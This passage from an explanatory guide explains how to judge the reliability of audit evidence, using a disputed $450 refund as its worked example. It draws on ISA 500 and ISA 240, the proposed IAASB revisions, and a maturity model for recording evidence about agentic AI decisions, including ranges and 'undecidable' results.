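The standard gives general guidance on which evidence is more reliable, while warning that there are important exceptions.

| Usually more reliable | Usually less reliable | In the refund case |
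|---|---|---|
| Independent outside source | Internal source | The payment company's record, compared with the shop's log |
| Internal record with effective controls | Internal record without them | A signed log, compared with one that an engineer can edit |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence obtained by inference or by asking | Reading the switch in the running program, compared with asking an engineer |
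| Written record | Oral account | The approval screen's list, compared with a supervisor's memory |
| Original | Copy | The trace file, compared with a screenshot of it |

The payment company illustrates one of the exceptions. It is the best source on whether the $450 moved, but it has no information on whether a supervisor approved the refund.

More evidence may not compensate for poor quality, according to the FRC edition. Ten exports that copied the same default value would be little better than one. Consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, usually provides more assurance than each item alone. Asking people questions is rarely enough by itself to show that a control works. A refusal to provide information is also evidence, so if the shop won't hand over the approval screen's list, an assessor should record the refusal.

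On 5 August 2026, IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, proposed changes to ISA 500 and two related standards. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, summarises them. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, not just consider them as the current rule requires. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. It also removes wording elsewhere in the standards about accepting documents as genuine. The changes are not final, and IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) invites comments until 15 December.

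IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the revised standard on fraud requires auditors to design their procedures without a bias towards supporting or contradicting management's claims. An assessor would break this principle by searching the shop's log only for approvals, or by searching only for missing approvals and ignoring the approval screen's list.

These rules require an auditor to do more work but set no stopping point. Under the standard, auditors use professional judgement to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the refund. Auditors accept this because no fixed formula would suit every company. The rules still prevent the common mistake of dismissing one awkward trace because three tidy documents contradict it. They would work better if the assessor recorded what remained unresolved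 and why further work stopped, so that others could challenge the decision.

### When the answer is a range or "undecidable"

A range is the right answer when the evidence rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one. In the likelihood calculation, the probability that the check had worked lay between 13% and 60%, depending on how often the log loses entries. Reporting the midpoint would hide the effect of that loss rate, which is the one fact the shop could measure. Similarly, an AgentStripes result of "one to two stripes" is more informative than either number alone, provided the assessor names the capability that nobody could assess.

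Some questions can't be settled from the surviving evidence. Suppose the shop's supervisors also approve refunds by phone, nobody records the calls, and the supervisor on duty on 5 June doesn't remember this refund. The trace and the approval screen would look the same whether or not somebody had approved the $450 by phone, so an assessor couldn't tell from the record whether the shop followed its policy.

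The assessor should not report this as a 50% probability, because readers could take the figure for a measurement. The assessor should also apply the verdict only to the question it concerns. The payment company's record still establishes that the money moved, and the replay that the software let a large refund through without pausing. The shop can repair the shortcut and start recording phone approvals without knowing what happened in that call.

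*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a way to record such results. For each fact that an outside party might need, the assessor notes whether the surviving records supply it in full, in part or not at all. If the records disagree, the assessor gives the fact a separate verdict, "conflicting", and keeps each value with its source. For the $450 refund, the assessor would record "approval required" from the export and "no approval" from the trace, without choosing between them. The next investigator could then look for a record that explains the difference.

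Solozobov has not yet built the rules for deciding which source should prevail, so the method preserves a disagreement but can't resolve it. The trial on 140 synthetic scenarios did not use the "conflicting" verdict. Solozobov's completeness score is the average of seven properties, so a record could score 6/7, or 86%, while missing the one fact in dispute. The overall maturity level avoids this problem because it is the lowest level among the properties that matter to the question.

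Before calling a question undecidable, an assessor should try to name a record or test that would answer it. If the organisation can still obtain that evidence, the question is only unanswered so far. If the organisation has the evidence but refuses to provide it, the report should say so, because "undecidable" would wrongly suggest that nobody could find out. Under the financial auditing standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.
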